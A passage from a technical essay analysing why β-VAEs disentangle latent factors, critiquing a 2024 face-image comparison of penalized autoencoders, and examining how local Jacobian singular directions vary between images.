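The prior treats the coordinates as independent, but this doesn't make them meaningful, because a standard normal distribution looks the same from every direction. Rolínek and colleagues show that rotating the code therefore leaves the ideal objective unchanged, just as it does the loss of a plain autoencoder. The diagonal posterior, which most people adopt to save computation, breaks this symmetry.

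Noise in coordinate j affects the decoded image through the j-th column of the decoder's Jacobian J_g. To first order, it adds τ_j² times the squared length of that column to the expected squared error. The KL term penalizes low noise through −log τ_j², which roughly fixes the product of all the noise levels. With that product fixed, the error is smallest when coordinates with long columns have little noise and those with short columns have more, and this minimum error depends on the product of the column lengths.

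Rolínek and colleagues work through a linear decoder that maps (x, y) to (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). The columns of its matrix have squared lengths 50 and 3. If the two noise standard deviations multiply to 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3), or 24.5. After rotating the latent space by 45 degrees, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error rises to 52.4. The original axes are not quite the best, because the columns aren't exactly perpendicular. Rotating the axes by about 5 degrees makes the columns perpendicular and lowers the error to 23.2.

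This holds in general. The product of the lengths of J_g's columns is never smaller than the volume of the box they span, and the two are equal only when the columns are perpendicular. Rotating the latent space changes the columns but not the volume, so the best rotation makes the columns perpendicular. Then J_gᵀJ_g is diagonal, and the coordinate axes are the right-singular vectors of J_g. If the posterior could have any covariance matrix, its noise could line up with those vectors however we rotated the axes, and the training loss would be the same for every rotation.

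A β-VAE is thus an attempt to make one fixed set of latent axes match the directions that an SVD computes separately at each point. If the match held everywhere, the right-singular vectors of the decoder's Jacobian would be the latent coordinate axes at every image. The left-singular vectors of the encoder's Jacobian would be the same axes if the encoder also inverted the decoder and ignored changes off the manifold.

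In real models, the decoder's right-singular vectors only partly align with the coordinate axes. Rolínek and colleagues measured how far the vectors were from the axes, where 0 means perfect alignment. They used dSprites, a set of small images of simple shapes that vary in position, size and rotation, and a synthetic set made by bending a square into six dimensions. The disentanglement score runs from 0 to 1.

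| Model | dSprites: distance | dSprites: disentanglement | Bent square: distance | Bent square: disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary VAE | 1.08 | 0.21 | not reported | not reported |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.62 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| β-VAE with full covariance | 1.73 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Random decoder | 1.86 | none | 0.89 | none |

The full-covariance model is the important comparison because it keeps the prior and β but loses the alignment. The β-VAE's 0.76 on dSprites is still well above zero, the value for perfect alignment. If only two axes accounted for the whole 0.76, they would be misaligned by about 31 degrees.

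### Later proofs and corrections

The 2019 theorem covers a simplified problem. It replaces the decoder with its linear approximation at each image, holds the encoder's means fixed apart from rotations, and assumes that every coordinate is either clearly active or clearly passive. The last assumption seems reasonable because the simplified KL term stayed within 3% of the true one for at least 90% of training on every data set.

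Allen, whose paper first circulated in 2024 as *Unpicking Data at the Seams*, replaces the approximation with an exact identity. The best Gaussian posterior for an image x has a covariance matrix Σ that satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βs²) · average of [ J_gᵀJ_g − (x − g(z))ᵀH ]

where H contains the decoder's second derivatives and the average runs over codes drawn from the posterior. This is the condition for the best Gaussian of any shape. A diagonal posterior can only meet it if the off-diagonal entries of the average are zero, so training favours decoders for which they are.

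The identity constrains an average of two terms, so their off-diagonal parts could cancel without either being zero. Allen has to assume that both terms are diagonal near the code, and suggests that the gaps in the argument may be why VAEs disentangle so inconsistently. A higher β widens the posteriors, so the pressure covers more of the latent space and the posteriors of neighbouring images overlap more. In Allen's experiments on dSprites, disentanglement broadly rose with β when the posteriors had diagonal covariances, but showed no clear trend with full covariances.

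Perpendicular columns are also not enough for disentanglement, which Allen defines as splitting the density of the decoded data into independent factors, one for each coordinate. Allen proves that the singular value for one coordinate must also stay the same when we move another. Polar coordinates fail this second condition. If a decoder places a dot at distance r and angle θ from the centre, the two columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular everywhere, but the column for θ has length r because the same turn moves the dot further when it is further out.

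In 2022, Reizinger and colleagues published another proof connecting the VAE objective to perpendicular columns in the decoder's Jacobian. Allen argues that it is invalid, partly because one step uses the inequality |a² − b²| ≤ (a − b)² (for vectors, with lengths in place of a and b). This inequality fails for a = 3 and b = 2, where the left side is 5 and the right side is 1. The conclusion may still be true, but the proof as written doesn't establish it. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) still cites it as a formal proof.

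### The linear case

The connection between the two methods is easiest to see when the encoder and decoder are linear and the data are normally distributed. Allen gives the solution for this case, building on earlier work on linear VAEs. Each active coordinate follows one principal direction of the data, and the coordinate axes are singular vectors of both the encoder and the decoder. With the effective noise βs² set to 1, if the data have variance λ > 1 along a principal direction, the decoder multiplies that coordinate by √(λ − 1). The encoder estimates the coordinate from noisy data, and the best estimate multiplies the data by √(λ − 1)/λ. A direction with variance below 1 gets no active coordinate.

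| Variance λ in the data | Decoder gain | Encoder gain | Fraction of a change that survives encoding and decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 10 | 0.099 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.01 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.01 |

If the data have only two factors, with variances 101 and 2, the encoder's singular values are 0.099 for the stronger factor and 0.5 for the weaker one. The weaker factor can also have the larger singular value in a plain autoencoder's encoder. The stronger factor has the larger singular value in the decoder's Jacobian and changes the output more in a standard traversal. Moving from −3 to 3 changes the output by 60 along the first coordinate and by 6 along the second.

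The encoder's gain peaks at λ = 2 and falls on both sides, so its order isn't simply the decoder's order reversed. A direction with variance 101 has the same gain as one with variance 1.01, which barely survives reconstruction, so we can't tell from the encoder's singular value alone whether a factor is dominant or almost discarded. The peak is always at twice the effective noise, so it also moves with β. With s² = 1, raising β from 1 to 4 would switch off the factor with variance 2 and move the peak to a variance of 8. The encoder's top-ranked direction can therefore depend on the β chosen before training.

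Weighting the encoder's Jacobian by the data covariance corrects the order of the singular values in this example. They become √((λ − 1)/λ), which always rises with λ and is 0.995 for the strong factor and 0.71 for the weak one. When comparing encoder singular vectors with the coordinates of a β-VAE, it is better to match them by direction than by rank.

### Blurred reconstructions

The last column of the table also shows a simple form of blur. A change along the direction with variance 2 loses half its size when the model encodes and decodes it, and changes along directions with variance below 1 disappear. Fine detail in photographs usually has little variance, so it is lost first. In a nonlinear model, overlapping posteriors have a similar effect, because when several images share a code, the decoder's best output is a weighted average of them.

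Pastrana found that digits became blurrier as β rose and were unrecognizable at β = 20. This blurring limits inspection, because a traversal can't show a feature that the decoder has averaged away. Allen lowered β from 1 to 0.001 during training on dSprites and got both sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement. This is encouraging, but dSprites images contain very little fine detail to lose.

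### No guarantee without assumptions

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about the model or the data. Their main argument uses the same rotation. If the true factors are independent and standard normal, the rotated ones are too, and the decoded images have exactly the same distribution, so no number of images can reveal which set is the true one. The argument also works for other continuous independent factors if we convert each to a standard normal variable, rotate, and convert back.

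A diagonal posterior avoids this argument only by adding the assumption that the right factors change the image in perpendicular directions. When that assumption is false, a β-VAE can learn the wrong axes. Suppose two independent factors a and b, each with variance 1, produce the two-pixel image a(10, 0) + b(6, 8). Their effects overlap in the first pixel. The principal directions are the sum and the difference of the two patterns, with variances 160 and 40, so a linear β-VAE would learn one coordinate for a + b and another for a − b, rather than one for each factor. Even the slightest overlap would mix the factors this much because the two patterns are equally strong; if one were much stronger, a slight overlap would have little effect.

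The success of a β-VAE therefore depends on how the variance in its data happens to be arranged. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) made this point and showed that perturbing the data can upset disentanglement. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) similarly attributes the success to distances between images under the reconstruction loss, which happen to correlate with the factors that people chose when building the data sets. In photographs of faces, smiling and turning the head both move the mouth, cheeks and eyes, so there is no particular reason for the two changes to be perpendicular in pixel space.

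Training is also unreliable from run to run. In *β-VAE Reproducibility* (2021), Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues report that Locatello and colleagues found random seeds and training settings to matter at least as much as the choice of model. Fil and colleagues repeated the original β-VAE experiment on dSprites. It scores a model by how accurately a simple classifier can tell from the model's codes which factor stayed fixed between pairs of images. With β = 4 and four factors, Higgins and colleagues had reported 99.2%, with a spread of 0.1. The repeat averaged 89%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and plain PCA also scored 89%. The original team discarded the worst half of its training runs, which may explain part of the gap between the two β-VAE results.

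Convolutional networks scored higher, often close to 100%, but a high score didn't guarantee readable traversals. In models with almost perfect scores, Fil and colleagues judged that generally only two of the five factors came out well, and even those might be mixed. They note that the metric is known to give 100% in some cases where one factor is still entangled. On a harder set of rendered robot scenes, the best score came from β = 0.1, so raising β doesn't always help. It helps to know how many runs were trained and how one was chosen when judging a traversal from a single β-VAE.

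### When two factors are equally strong

When singular values are equal, the preference for perpendicular columns no longer determines which directions the columns take. Rotating two perpendicular columns of equal length within their plane leaves them perpendicular and equally long, so the objective's value doesn't change.

*Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization* (Rhodes and Lee, 2021) introduces a data set with this problem, made up of images of three identical black dots on a white background. Moving any dot should change the picture by the same amount, so training a β-VAE doesn't favor giving each dot its own coordinates. For the same reason, an SVD at a single image wouldn't separate the dots either.

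Rhodes and Lee's solution was to penalize the L1 norm of J_g, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If two columns are (10, 0) and (0, 10), this sum is 20. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes every entry 7.07 in size and raises the sum to 28.3, while the sum of squares stays at 200. The penalty therefore favours coordinates that each change a few pixels, such as those around one dot.

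They trained ten models of each kind with β = 4, ten latent coordinates and half a million images. At a sample image, the columns of the penalized model's Jacobian mostly showed individual dots moving, while those of the β-VAE showed mixtures of these movements. The penalty also helped to separate the arms in images made by tiling four photographs of a robot arm.

Rhodes and Lee found that the improvement was local. The penalized models had significantly higher standard disentanglement scores on groups of images whose true factors varied over only about 1% of their range, but there was no detectable difference when the factors varied over the full range. A coordinate could follow one dot in some images and a different dot in others, so we can't infer from a clean traversal at one image what the coordinate does elsewhere.

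The penalty also has its own built-in assumption, that separate factors affect separate pixels. Rhodes and Lee don't expect it to help much with pictures of a single robot, whose main movements all change the same region. Lighting and head pose in a portrait would probably cause the same problem. Training with the penalty is also slow because it requires the full decoder Jacobian. One model took about 2.5 hours to train instead of 45 minutes.

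### Evidence since then

Simon and colleagues tested the role of the diagonal posterior by replacing it, in a β-VAE, with a normalizing flow, a flexible invertible network that can represent distributions of almost any shape. Averaged over ten seeds, a standard disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a set of rendered coloured objects. The flow should help the codes match the prior, so the scores should have risen if independence were what mattered. A flow changes more about training than the alignment of the axes, so this comparison is less clean than the one with a full covariance matrix, but both support the same conclusion.

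Allen found the same pattern in photographs. On CelebA, a large set of celebrity portraits, a diagonal posterior with β = 4 gave separate coordinates for background shade, face direction and lighting. With a full covariance matrix, the coordinates mixed these factors more. Reconstructions were about equally good, which suggests that the diagonal posterior mainly rotates the latent axes and barely reduces image quality. However, these judgements come from sample traversals, and the portraits have no list of true factors to check them against.

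Simon and colleagues also prove that the true factors can be recovered without labels, even when they are correlated, if they change the data in perpendicular directions and every combination of their values can occur. The proof also needs some technical conditions, including one on how the perpendicular directions may turn from place to place. Their example is a ball on a rectangular field. The ball's horizontal and vertical positions qualify because every combination is possible. Its distance and angle from the centre don't, because a distance that fits inside the field towards a corner may fall outside it towards a side. By the same rule, distance and angle would qualify instead if the field were shaped like a slice of a ring.

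This seems to spell out one set of assumptions under which the impossibility result no longer applies, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to that result. Their main experiments used synthetic data built to satisfy the assumptions. Models with a penalty for non-perpendicular columns often came close to perfect recovery on these data, while those without it failed. The experiments don't show whether smiles, lighting and head pose satisfy the assumptions, and overlapping changes probably don't.

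Trained β-VAEs don't fully satisfy the first assumption either. *From Core to Detail* (2026) measures how far the columns of a decoder's Jacobian are from perpendicular by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the product of their lengths to the volume they span, then dividing by the number of columns. The result is zero only when all the columns are perpendicular. For a β-VAE with 32 coordinates, it was 0.50. Two columns about 22 degrees apart would give the same value, but with 32 columns, many smaller departures from perpendicular can add up to it. Passive coordinates could also account for some of it, because their columns are nearly zero and may point in any direction.

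We can check this for any model by computing J_gᵀJ_g at the image we want to inspect and keeping only the active coordinates. If the off-diagonal entries are small compared with the diagonal ones, and no two diagonal entries are nearly equal, then traversing a coordinate and traversing the matching right-singular vector of the decoder will produce almost the same pictures. Otherwise, the two methods move in different directions, and we shouldn't expect their pictures to agree.

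## The 2024 face-image comparison

Scarvelis and Solomon trained three models on the portraits in CelebA: an autoencoder with their penalty, an autoencoder without it, and a β-VAE. They traversed each model's latent space from the same training photograph and described how the decoded faces changed. The experiment illustrates a possible use for the penalty and takes up much less of their paper than the theorem and the denoiser.

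### The three models

Both autoencoders work on 256 × 256 colour photographs. The encoder receives an 80 × 80 block of the lowest-frequency coefficients from the discrete cosine transform of each colour channel, a total of 19,200 numbers. It has one hidden layer of 10,000 units, an output code of 700 numbers, and about 199 million weights. The decoder has the same layers in reverse, followed by the inverse transform and the U-Net.

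Training minimizes half the squared reconstruction error plus η times the penalty on the encoder, with η = 0 for the plain autoencoder and η = 0.5 for the penalized one. Both were trained for four passes through the training photographs, using the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0001. Scarvelis and Solomon don't give the size of the noise they used to estimate the penalty. They also don't say whether their code sums the squared error over the image, as the printed formula does, or averages it. Averaging over the 196,608 numbers in a photograph would make η almost 200,000 times as strong relative to the reconstruction error, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to find out which method they used.

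They used the β-VAE code from Subramanian's *PyTorch VAE* (2020), a collection of VAE implementations. They kept the default settings, including β = 10, but set the code length to 32 because this gave more meaningful traversals.

| | Plain autoencoder | Penalized autoencoder | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code length | 700 | 700 | 32 |
| Decoder | two layers, inverse transform, U-Net | the same | from the ready-made code |
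| Training time on one V100 graphics card | about 4 hours | about 4 hours | about 30 minutes |
| Directions | first five left-singular vectors | first five left-singular vectors | coordinates 1, 2 and 11 |
| Range | α from −20,000 to 20,000 | α from −2,000 to 2,000 | coordinate value from −3 to 3 |
| Visible changes | colours only | tint, facial expression | meaningful changes, but blurred |

### What changed in the faces

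In the penalized autoencoder, moving along u₁ changed the tint and moving along u₂ changed the facial expression. Scarvelis and Solomon call these traversals meaningful, and don't describe the other three directions individually. In the plain autoencoder, the traversals changed the colours but no other attribute they considered meaningful. Changing the β-VAE's coordinates produced meaningful changes, but its faces were very blurred. The penalized autoencoder's reconstructions kept finer detail.

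They conjecture that their model does better because its latent space is low-dimensional near each face but unconstrained overall. Suppose there were ten kinds of face and each kind varied in three ways of its own. Three directions would be enough to describe the variation near any one face, but the whole collection would need thirty. A code with only a few useful coordinates would have to drop some of the thirty. A 700-number code has room for all of them, and its encoder could still respond to only three near any one face.

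With a single hidden layer, their encoder has the Jacobian J = W₂DW₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the two weight matrices and D is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of each hidden unit at x. The weights are the same for every face, so only D changes from one face to another. Training could lower the rank of J near one face by making most hidden units flat there, while leaving different units responsive near other faces. Measurements could confirm this by showing that each face has only a few large singular values, but that the leading u vectors from many faces together span many dimensions. Scarvelis and Solomon report neither quantity for the face encoder.

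The conjecture is less convincing as an explanation of sharpness. The plain autoencoder has the same code length and decoder, but no penalty pushing its Jacobian towards low rank. Adding a penalty can't reduce the lowest reconstruction error that a network can reach on its training images, so a fully trained plain autoencoder should reproduce them at least as accurately as the penalized one. If it does, fine detail doesn't depend on the low-rank penalty. The penalty might still be useful if it makes the directions easier to read with little loss of detail, but judging that requires the reconstruction errors of all three models, which the paper doesn't include.

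### Plain against penalized

This comparison is the stronger half of the experiment because the two autoencoders share their architecture, data, optimizer and training length, so the difference between their traversals probably comes from the penalty. The main alternative explanation is chance, since two networks trained from different random starting weights can have different leading directions even with identical settings. Scarvelis and Solomon don't report a second training run of either model.

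They also show only one photograph. Even if that face was chosen at random, one success in one attempt shows only that the penalized encoder has an expression direction among its first five at more than 5% of faces, at the usual 95% confidence level. The photograph comes from the training set, which the networks had seen four times, so the result may not carry over to new faces.

The plain autoencoder's result covers only five of its 700 directions, so a direction for expression could have ranked lower. If the encoder's singular values were close together, its first five vectors could also be arbitrary mixtures of many changes, and colour is easy to notice in a mixture because it affects the whole picture. The result is evidence that expression wasn't prominent among the plain encoder's leading directions at this face, but it doesn't show that the plain code lacks a direction for expression.

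The step sizes differ as well. Each u_d has length 1 spread over 700 numbers, so a step of 20,000 changes the numbers in the code by a root mean square of about 756, and a step of 2,000 by about 76. Large steps aren't suspicious in themselves. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026), a study of networks that generate images by removing noise, finds similar directions in the latent space of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and multiplies each by 100 before decoding it, because directions of length 1 don't produce meaningful pictures. The frequency transform may partly explain the large steps in the face models. By default, the software package that Scarvelis and Solomon used for it returns coefficients hundreds of times larger than a length-preserving transform would, and large inputs tend to produce large codes. They don't say whether they changed the default.

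The tenfold difference in the range of α between the two autoencoders may mean that the penalty shrank the codes about tenfold along these directions instead of lowering the rank, which is a risk with encoder-only penalties. This range is the only published number that bears on the question, and it is weak evidence because the ranges may have been chosen to give good pictures. If the plain autoencoder's traversal went much further beyond the codes of real faces, its decoder may have produced colour shifts because it had not been trained on such codes.

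Finally, the penalty applies only to the encoder, but each decoder trained alongside its own encoder and adapted to it, so the experiment compares two encoder-decoder pairs. A change of expression might appear in one pair and not the other because the decoders respond differently to similar steps. Training a new decoder for each encoder would help rule this out.

Even with these doubts, the contrast is worth following up. A smile changes far fewer pixels than a tint does, so it's somewhat surprising that the second direction is a smile. The plain autoencoder with the same architecture had no smile among its first five directions. I wouldn't generalize beyond this one face, though.

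### Penalized autoencoder against β-VAE

The β-VAE's faces are already blurred at α = 0, where each model reconstructs the photograph before any step is taken, so the choice of directions does not cause the blur. The quality of a reconstruction depends on how much information the code holds and how well the decoder uses it.

The β-VAE was at a disadvantage on both counts. Its code has 32 numbers instead of 700, and training adds noise to them. It has no U-Net to fill in detail, and it trained for about an eighth of the time. Its images were probably smaller too. Subramanian notes that the models in *PyTorch VAE* work with 64 × 64 images, and Scarvelis and Solomon mention changing only the code length. If Scarvelis and Solomon kept that size, the β-VAE produced a sixteenth as many pixels as the autoencoders, and its faces would look soft next to the autoencoders' faces even if every pixel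 were correct.

Training time can affect the directions as well as the sharpness. In *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, the leading directions became sharper and covered more kinds of variation as training went on. This is a good reason not to compare a 30-minute model with a 4-hour one, although that paper studied a different kind of network and its evidence is a set of example pictures.

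Scarvelis and Solomon also selected the directions differently for the two kinds of model. For the autoencoders, they took the first five singular vectors, regardless of what those showed. For the β-VAE, they took coordinates 1, 2 and 11, the first three that gave meaningful traversals at this photograph, which implies that coordinates 3 to 10 did not. Under the autoencoders' rule, they would have shown the β-VAE's coordinates 1 to 5, two of them meaningful. They also describe two directions individually for the penalized autoencoder. This match is weak evidence that the models are comparable, because a β-VAE's coordinates come in no particular order, whereas singular vectors are ranked. But the published pictures can't establish which model has the larger share of readable directions.

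The comparison shows traversals of the penalized autoencoder only along singular vectors and of the β-VAE only along coordinates, so both the model and the method of choosing directions differ. If one set of traversals is easier to read, either difference could be the reason. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that an autoencoder can have some readable local directions without the heavy blur of this particular β-VAE.

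### Publication and later work

Scarvelis and Solomon released the paper in May 2024 and revised it that October. It then appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, a large peer-reviewed machine learning conference. Acceptance applies to the paper as a whole, so it isn't much evidence about a demonstration on one photograph. The conference's page for the paper has a supplement but no code, and Scarvelis's own page doesn't link to any code either.

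Nobody seems to have published a replication of the face experiment. The abstract for Scarvelis's May 2025 talk on the work still listed representation learning as one application but mentioned no new results with faces. Walker and colleagues used the two-stage penalty in 2026, but only on classifiers.

The closest later evidence may be the denoiser study, which compares a network with and without a different regularizer. The leading directions changed the picture more with the regularizer than without it. Larger changes are easier to see but not necessarily easier to name, and this study also relies on examples.

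### A fairer comparison

A rerun should use the same image size, encoder, decoder and number of training passes for every model, and train each with codes of both 32 and 700 numbers. Besides the three original models, it should include an autoencoder with a plain squared Frobenius penalty, to test whether the nuclear norm matters. It should also try each penalty at several strengths and plot readability against reconstruction error, to show whether one model offers a better trade-off or just had a milder penalty.

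After training, the researchers could freeze each encoder and train a new decoder on its codes, with the same architecture and no added noise. For the β-VAE, the new decoder would receive the means. Any remaining difference in sharpness would then mostly reflect what the codes contain.

Three penalty strengths for each of the three penalized models, plus the plain autoencoder, make ten settings. With two code lengths and five random seeds, that is 100 training runs. Each run takes four hours, plus up to four more for the new decoder, so the total is up to about 800 hours on one V100, or just over four days on eight. Computing the Jacobians adds little time, because for an encoder with one hidden layer the formula W₂DW₁ gives each one directly.

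A random number generator should pick the faces from outside the training set before anyone looks at a traversal. With 200 faces, the estimated share of faces at which a given model has an expression direction would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points. That margin covers only the choice of faces and not differences between seeds, so the results for the five seeds should also appear separately.

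All traversals should add steps from −3 to 3 standard deviations of the codes along the chosen direction. This also suits the β-VAE's unused coordinates, whose means hardly vary, so the steps are tiny and the image stays the same. The β-VAE's coordinates also need to be ranked, and ranking them by average KL penalty is reasonable. The researchers should then publish every direction up to a fixed rank, including those that show nothing.

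A classifier could replace judgement by eye by scoring each decoded face for attributes such as smiling. CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, so training one is straightforward. The picture's average colour measures tint directly, without a classifier. A direction that raises the smiling score without changing the average colour would count as an expression direction, and one that changes both would count as a mixture. Blur could lower the classifier's accuracy and make the β-VAE look worse than it is, so the classifier should train on both blurred and sharp faces. Random directions need the same scoring, because people in an earlier study of image generators found them about as easy to describe as the leading directions.

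An SVD of the β-VAE's encoder, using the mean as its output, would be the most informative addition and would take the least compute, at 32 backward passes per face. Traversing the left-singular vectors and the latent coordinates with the same decoder would compare the two methods while holding the model and the sharpness fixed. If the vectors lie along the coordinate axes, the two sets of pictures will be nearly identical, and the difference in the original experiment must come from the models. The same test could be run on the penalized autoencoder. If its single coordinates changed expression as cleanly as its singular vectors do, the SVD would be adding nothing.

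## Whether a direction found at one point holds at others

In the 2024 comparison, Scarvelis and Solomon computed the second left-singular vector from one photograph and found that moving along it changed a face's expression. At another photograph, the second vector may have a different effect. If they are right that the encoder responds to different directions near different kinds of face, the leading vectors must change from face to face.

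### How the vectors change between points

A linear encoder has the same Jacobian everywhere, but a nonlinear encoder's Jacobian depends on the input. Take an encoder that maps two positive inputs (x₁, x₂) to the code (x₁²/2, x₂). Its Jacobian has x₁ and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At x₁ = 2, the singular values are 2 and 1, and the first singular vector points along x₁. At x₁ = 0.5, they are 1 and 0.5, and the first singular vector points along x₂. The label "changes x₂" is therefore right for the second singular vector at x₁ = 2 but wrong at x₁ = 0.5, where the same direction is ranked first.

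We can correct for such swaps by matching directions by angle instead of rank. Choi and colleagues do this when they follow a curved path through a generator's latent space. At each new point, they choose the singular vector whose inner product with the previous direction has the largest absolute value, and reverse it if that inner product is negative. Without the reversal, a singular vector's arbitrary sign could make two identical directions look like opposites.

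Matching doesn't help if the direction itself changes from point to point. Suppose the codes of a rotating object lie on a circle. The direction that represents rotation is tangent to the circle, so it turns by 90 degrees over a quarter of the circle, and no single direction works at every point.

### Near-equal singular values

The vectors can also turn far when the encoder has barely changed, as in the earlier example of a 32-degree turn. The Jacobian in that example has rows (1.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 1.00). It is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so its left-singular vectors are its eigenvectors. For a symmetric 2×2 matrix with diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b, the leading eigenvector makes an angle θ with the first axis, where tan 2θ = 2b/(a − c). Here tan 2θ = 0.02/0.01 = 2, so 2θ is 63.4 degrees and θ is 31.7 degrees.

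The off-diagonal entries turn u₁ from (1, 0) to (0.85, 0.53) but barely change the singular values, which move from 1.01 and 1.00 to 1.016 and 0.994. If the first axis stood for expression and the second for tint, u₁ would change from pure expression to a mixture with 28% of its squared length in tint. At a neighbouring image where the off-diagonal entries were −0.01, u₁ would turn 32 degrees the other way, and the leading vectors at the two images would be 63 degrees apart.

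The same formula describes what happens as two directions swap order. If the off-diagonal entries stay at 0.01 and the first diagonal entry falls from 1.01 to 0.99, the angle of u₁ goes from 32 degrees to 58. Halfway through, the angle is 45 degrees and u₁ is an equal mixture of the two axes. With off-diagonal entries of exactly zero, u₁ would jump straight from one axis to the other, but those entries will rarely be exactly zero in a trained network. We should therefore expect the leading vectors to blend two attributes at some images, even if they separate the same attributes well elsewhere.

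Two standard bounds limit how much the singular values and directions can change between points. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* uses both for averaged Jacobians. Let E be the change in the Jacobian and ‖E‖ its largest singular value. No singular value can change by more than ‖E‖. If the gap Δₖ = σₖ − σₖ₊₁ is larger than ‖E‖, the span of the first k singular vectors turns by an angle whose sine is at most ‖E‖/(Δₖ − ‖E‖). In the worked example, ‖E‖ and the gap after u₁ are both 0.01, so the second bound does not apply. If the singular values were 5 and 1 with the same ‖E‖, it would limit the turn to 0.14 degrees.

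When we compare two photographs, E is the whole difference between their Jacobians. A singular-value gap that keeps u₁ stable when a little noise is added to one photograph may be much too narrow to keep it stable across a data set.

The span of several vectors can be stable even when the individual vectors are not. If the example has a third direction, with diagonal entries of 1.01, 1.00 and 0.2 and every off-diagonal entry equal to 0.01, the leading vector still turns by about 32 degrees, but the plane that contains u₁ and u₂ tilts by only about 1 degree. The encoder clearly responds more to directions in this plane than to the third direction, but its responses within the plane are too similar to determine two stable axes.

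Separately trained models show a similar pattern. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) compares autoencoders that differ only in how strongly training favours sparse codes. Individual latents agreed by only 15–50%, while the subspaces they spanned agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. The study compares models rather than data points, and its latents aren't singular vectors, but its results are a reason not to assume that when single directions differ, everything the model represents differs too.

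### Comparing subspaces by principal angles

Principal angles measure how far two subspaces differ, regardless of the axes used to describe them. Let the columns of Uₖ and U′ₖ be the first k left-singular vectors at two different images. The singular values of UₖᵀU′ₖ are the cosines of the principal angles. The smallest angle is between the closest pair of vectors, one from each subspace. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to the pairs already chosen. In the three-direction example with k = 2, the angles are 0 and about 1 degree. Flipping signs or swapping u₁ with u₂ doesn't change them.

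It's best to cut the list of vectors at a clear gap between singular values. If the singular values are 5, 4.9, 1.2 and 1.1, then k = 2 gives a stable subspace, while k = 1 and k = 3 each separate two nearly equal values. It helps to report the singular values on both sides of the cut along with the angles, so that readers can judge whether a large angle was almost inevitable. If the values decline smoothly, no choice of k is natural, and it is safer to report the angles for several values of k.

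The angles also need a random baseline. In a code of 700 numbers, two random five-dimensional subspaces have an average squared cosine of 5/700, or about 0.007. For two random 350-dimensional subspaces the average is 0.5, and two 700-dimensional ones always coincide. An overlap of 0.5 is therefore far above chance for five-dimensional subspaces but no better than chance for 350-dimensional ones. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama does arithmetic with cyclic concepts, averages the cosines between the subspaces it finds and compares the result with 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces.

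A single number for the distance between two subspaces can hide how much they share. Choi and colleagues use two metrics. Their projection metric, for subspaces of equal dimension, is the sine of the largest principal angle. Their geodesic metric is the square root of the sum of all the squared principal angles. If two ten-dimensional subspaces share nine directions and their tenth directions are perpendicular, the projection metric is 1, the same as for two completely perpendicular subspaces. The geodesic metric is 1.57 out of a possible 4.97.

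To check one named direction u from the first image, we can compute ‖U′ₖᵀu‖², the fraction of its squared length that lies in the leading subspace of the second image. If the fraction is 0.9 but no single singular vector in that subspace is close to u, the leading singular vectors at the second image are probably mixtures of u and its neighbours. If the fraction is near k/n, where n is the length of the code, u lies in the subspace no more than a random direction would on average.

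The noisy copies used to reveal kinks can also help explain why u₁ differs between photographs. If u₁ changes direction as much between noisy copies of one photograph as between different photographs, the cause is more likely to be near-equal singular values or kinks in the network than differences in what the photographs show.

### How far local directions agree in a face generator

Choi and colleagues made the most direct test of agreement between points. They used the first stage of a StyleGAN2 trained on portraits, which outputs a code of 512 numbers. For subspaces of many sizes, they measured how far apart the local directions were at two random codes, and at two codes whose noise inputs were only 0.1 apart. They also measured how far the local directions were from two sets of global ones, those of GANSpace, which runs PCA on many codes, and those of SeFa, which uses the generator's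 first weights. Each of the four comparisons used 1,000 samples, and 100 pairs of random bases served as a baseline.

On both metrics, distances were smallest for neighbouring codes, much larger for unrelated codes, and largest for random bases. So the leading directions at two unrelated faces have something in common, but far less than those at two nearly identical faces.

The local directions at one face were closer to GANSpace's global directions than to the local directions at another random face. At least in this model, PCA over many codes would therefore be a better source of directions for a new face than the local directions at one other face, if they can't be computed at the new face itself. SeFa's directions were also closer than those of a random face on some metrics, but not on others.

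Two random noise inputs to StyleGAN2 are typically about 32 apart, so neighbouring codes at a distance of 0.1 are separated by only 0.3% of that. Choi and colleagues found that the disagreement grew steadily with distance. At 0.5, it was still well below the distance to GANSpace's directions. But 0.5 is less than 2% of the usual separation, so we can't tell from this how similar two faces must be before their directions agree. The network is also piecewise linear, which may account for some of the agreement between close neighbours.

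One of their editing experiments suggests that a direction can gradually change meaning even when each local vector closely matches the one before it. They started from a global direction for "old", which another method had derived from text. In one version, they chose the local singular vector most similar to it at the starting face, then matched each new vector to the previous one. The faces stayed realistic but didn't reliably age. In the other version, they chose the local vector most similar to the global direction at every step, and the faces did age, in a variety of ways. The evidence consists of example pictures.

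### Moving a direction to another photograph

Park and colleagues tried to reuse directions across images in a diffusion model. They kept the top 50 pairs of singular vectors for the encoding half of its U-Net, which ends at the narrowest layer. They then looked at the edits that the v vectors produced and named them by hand.

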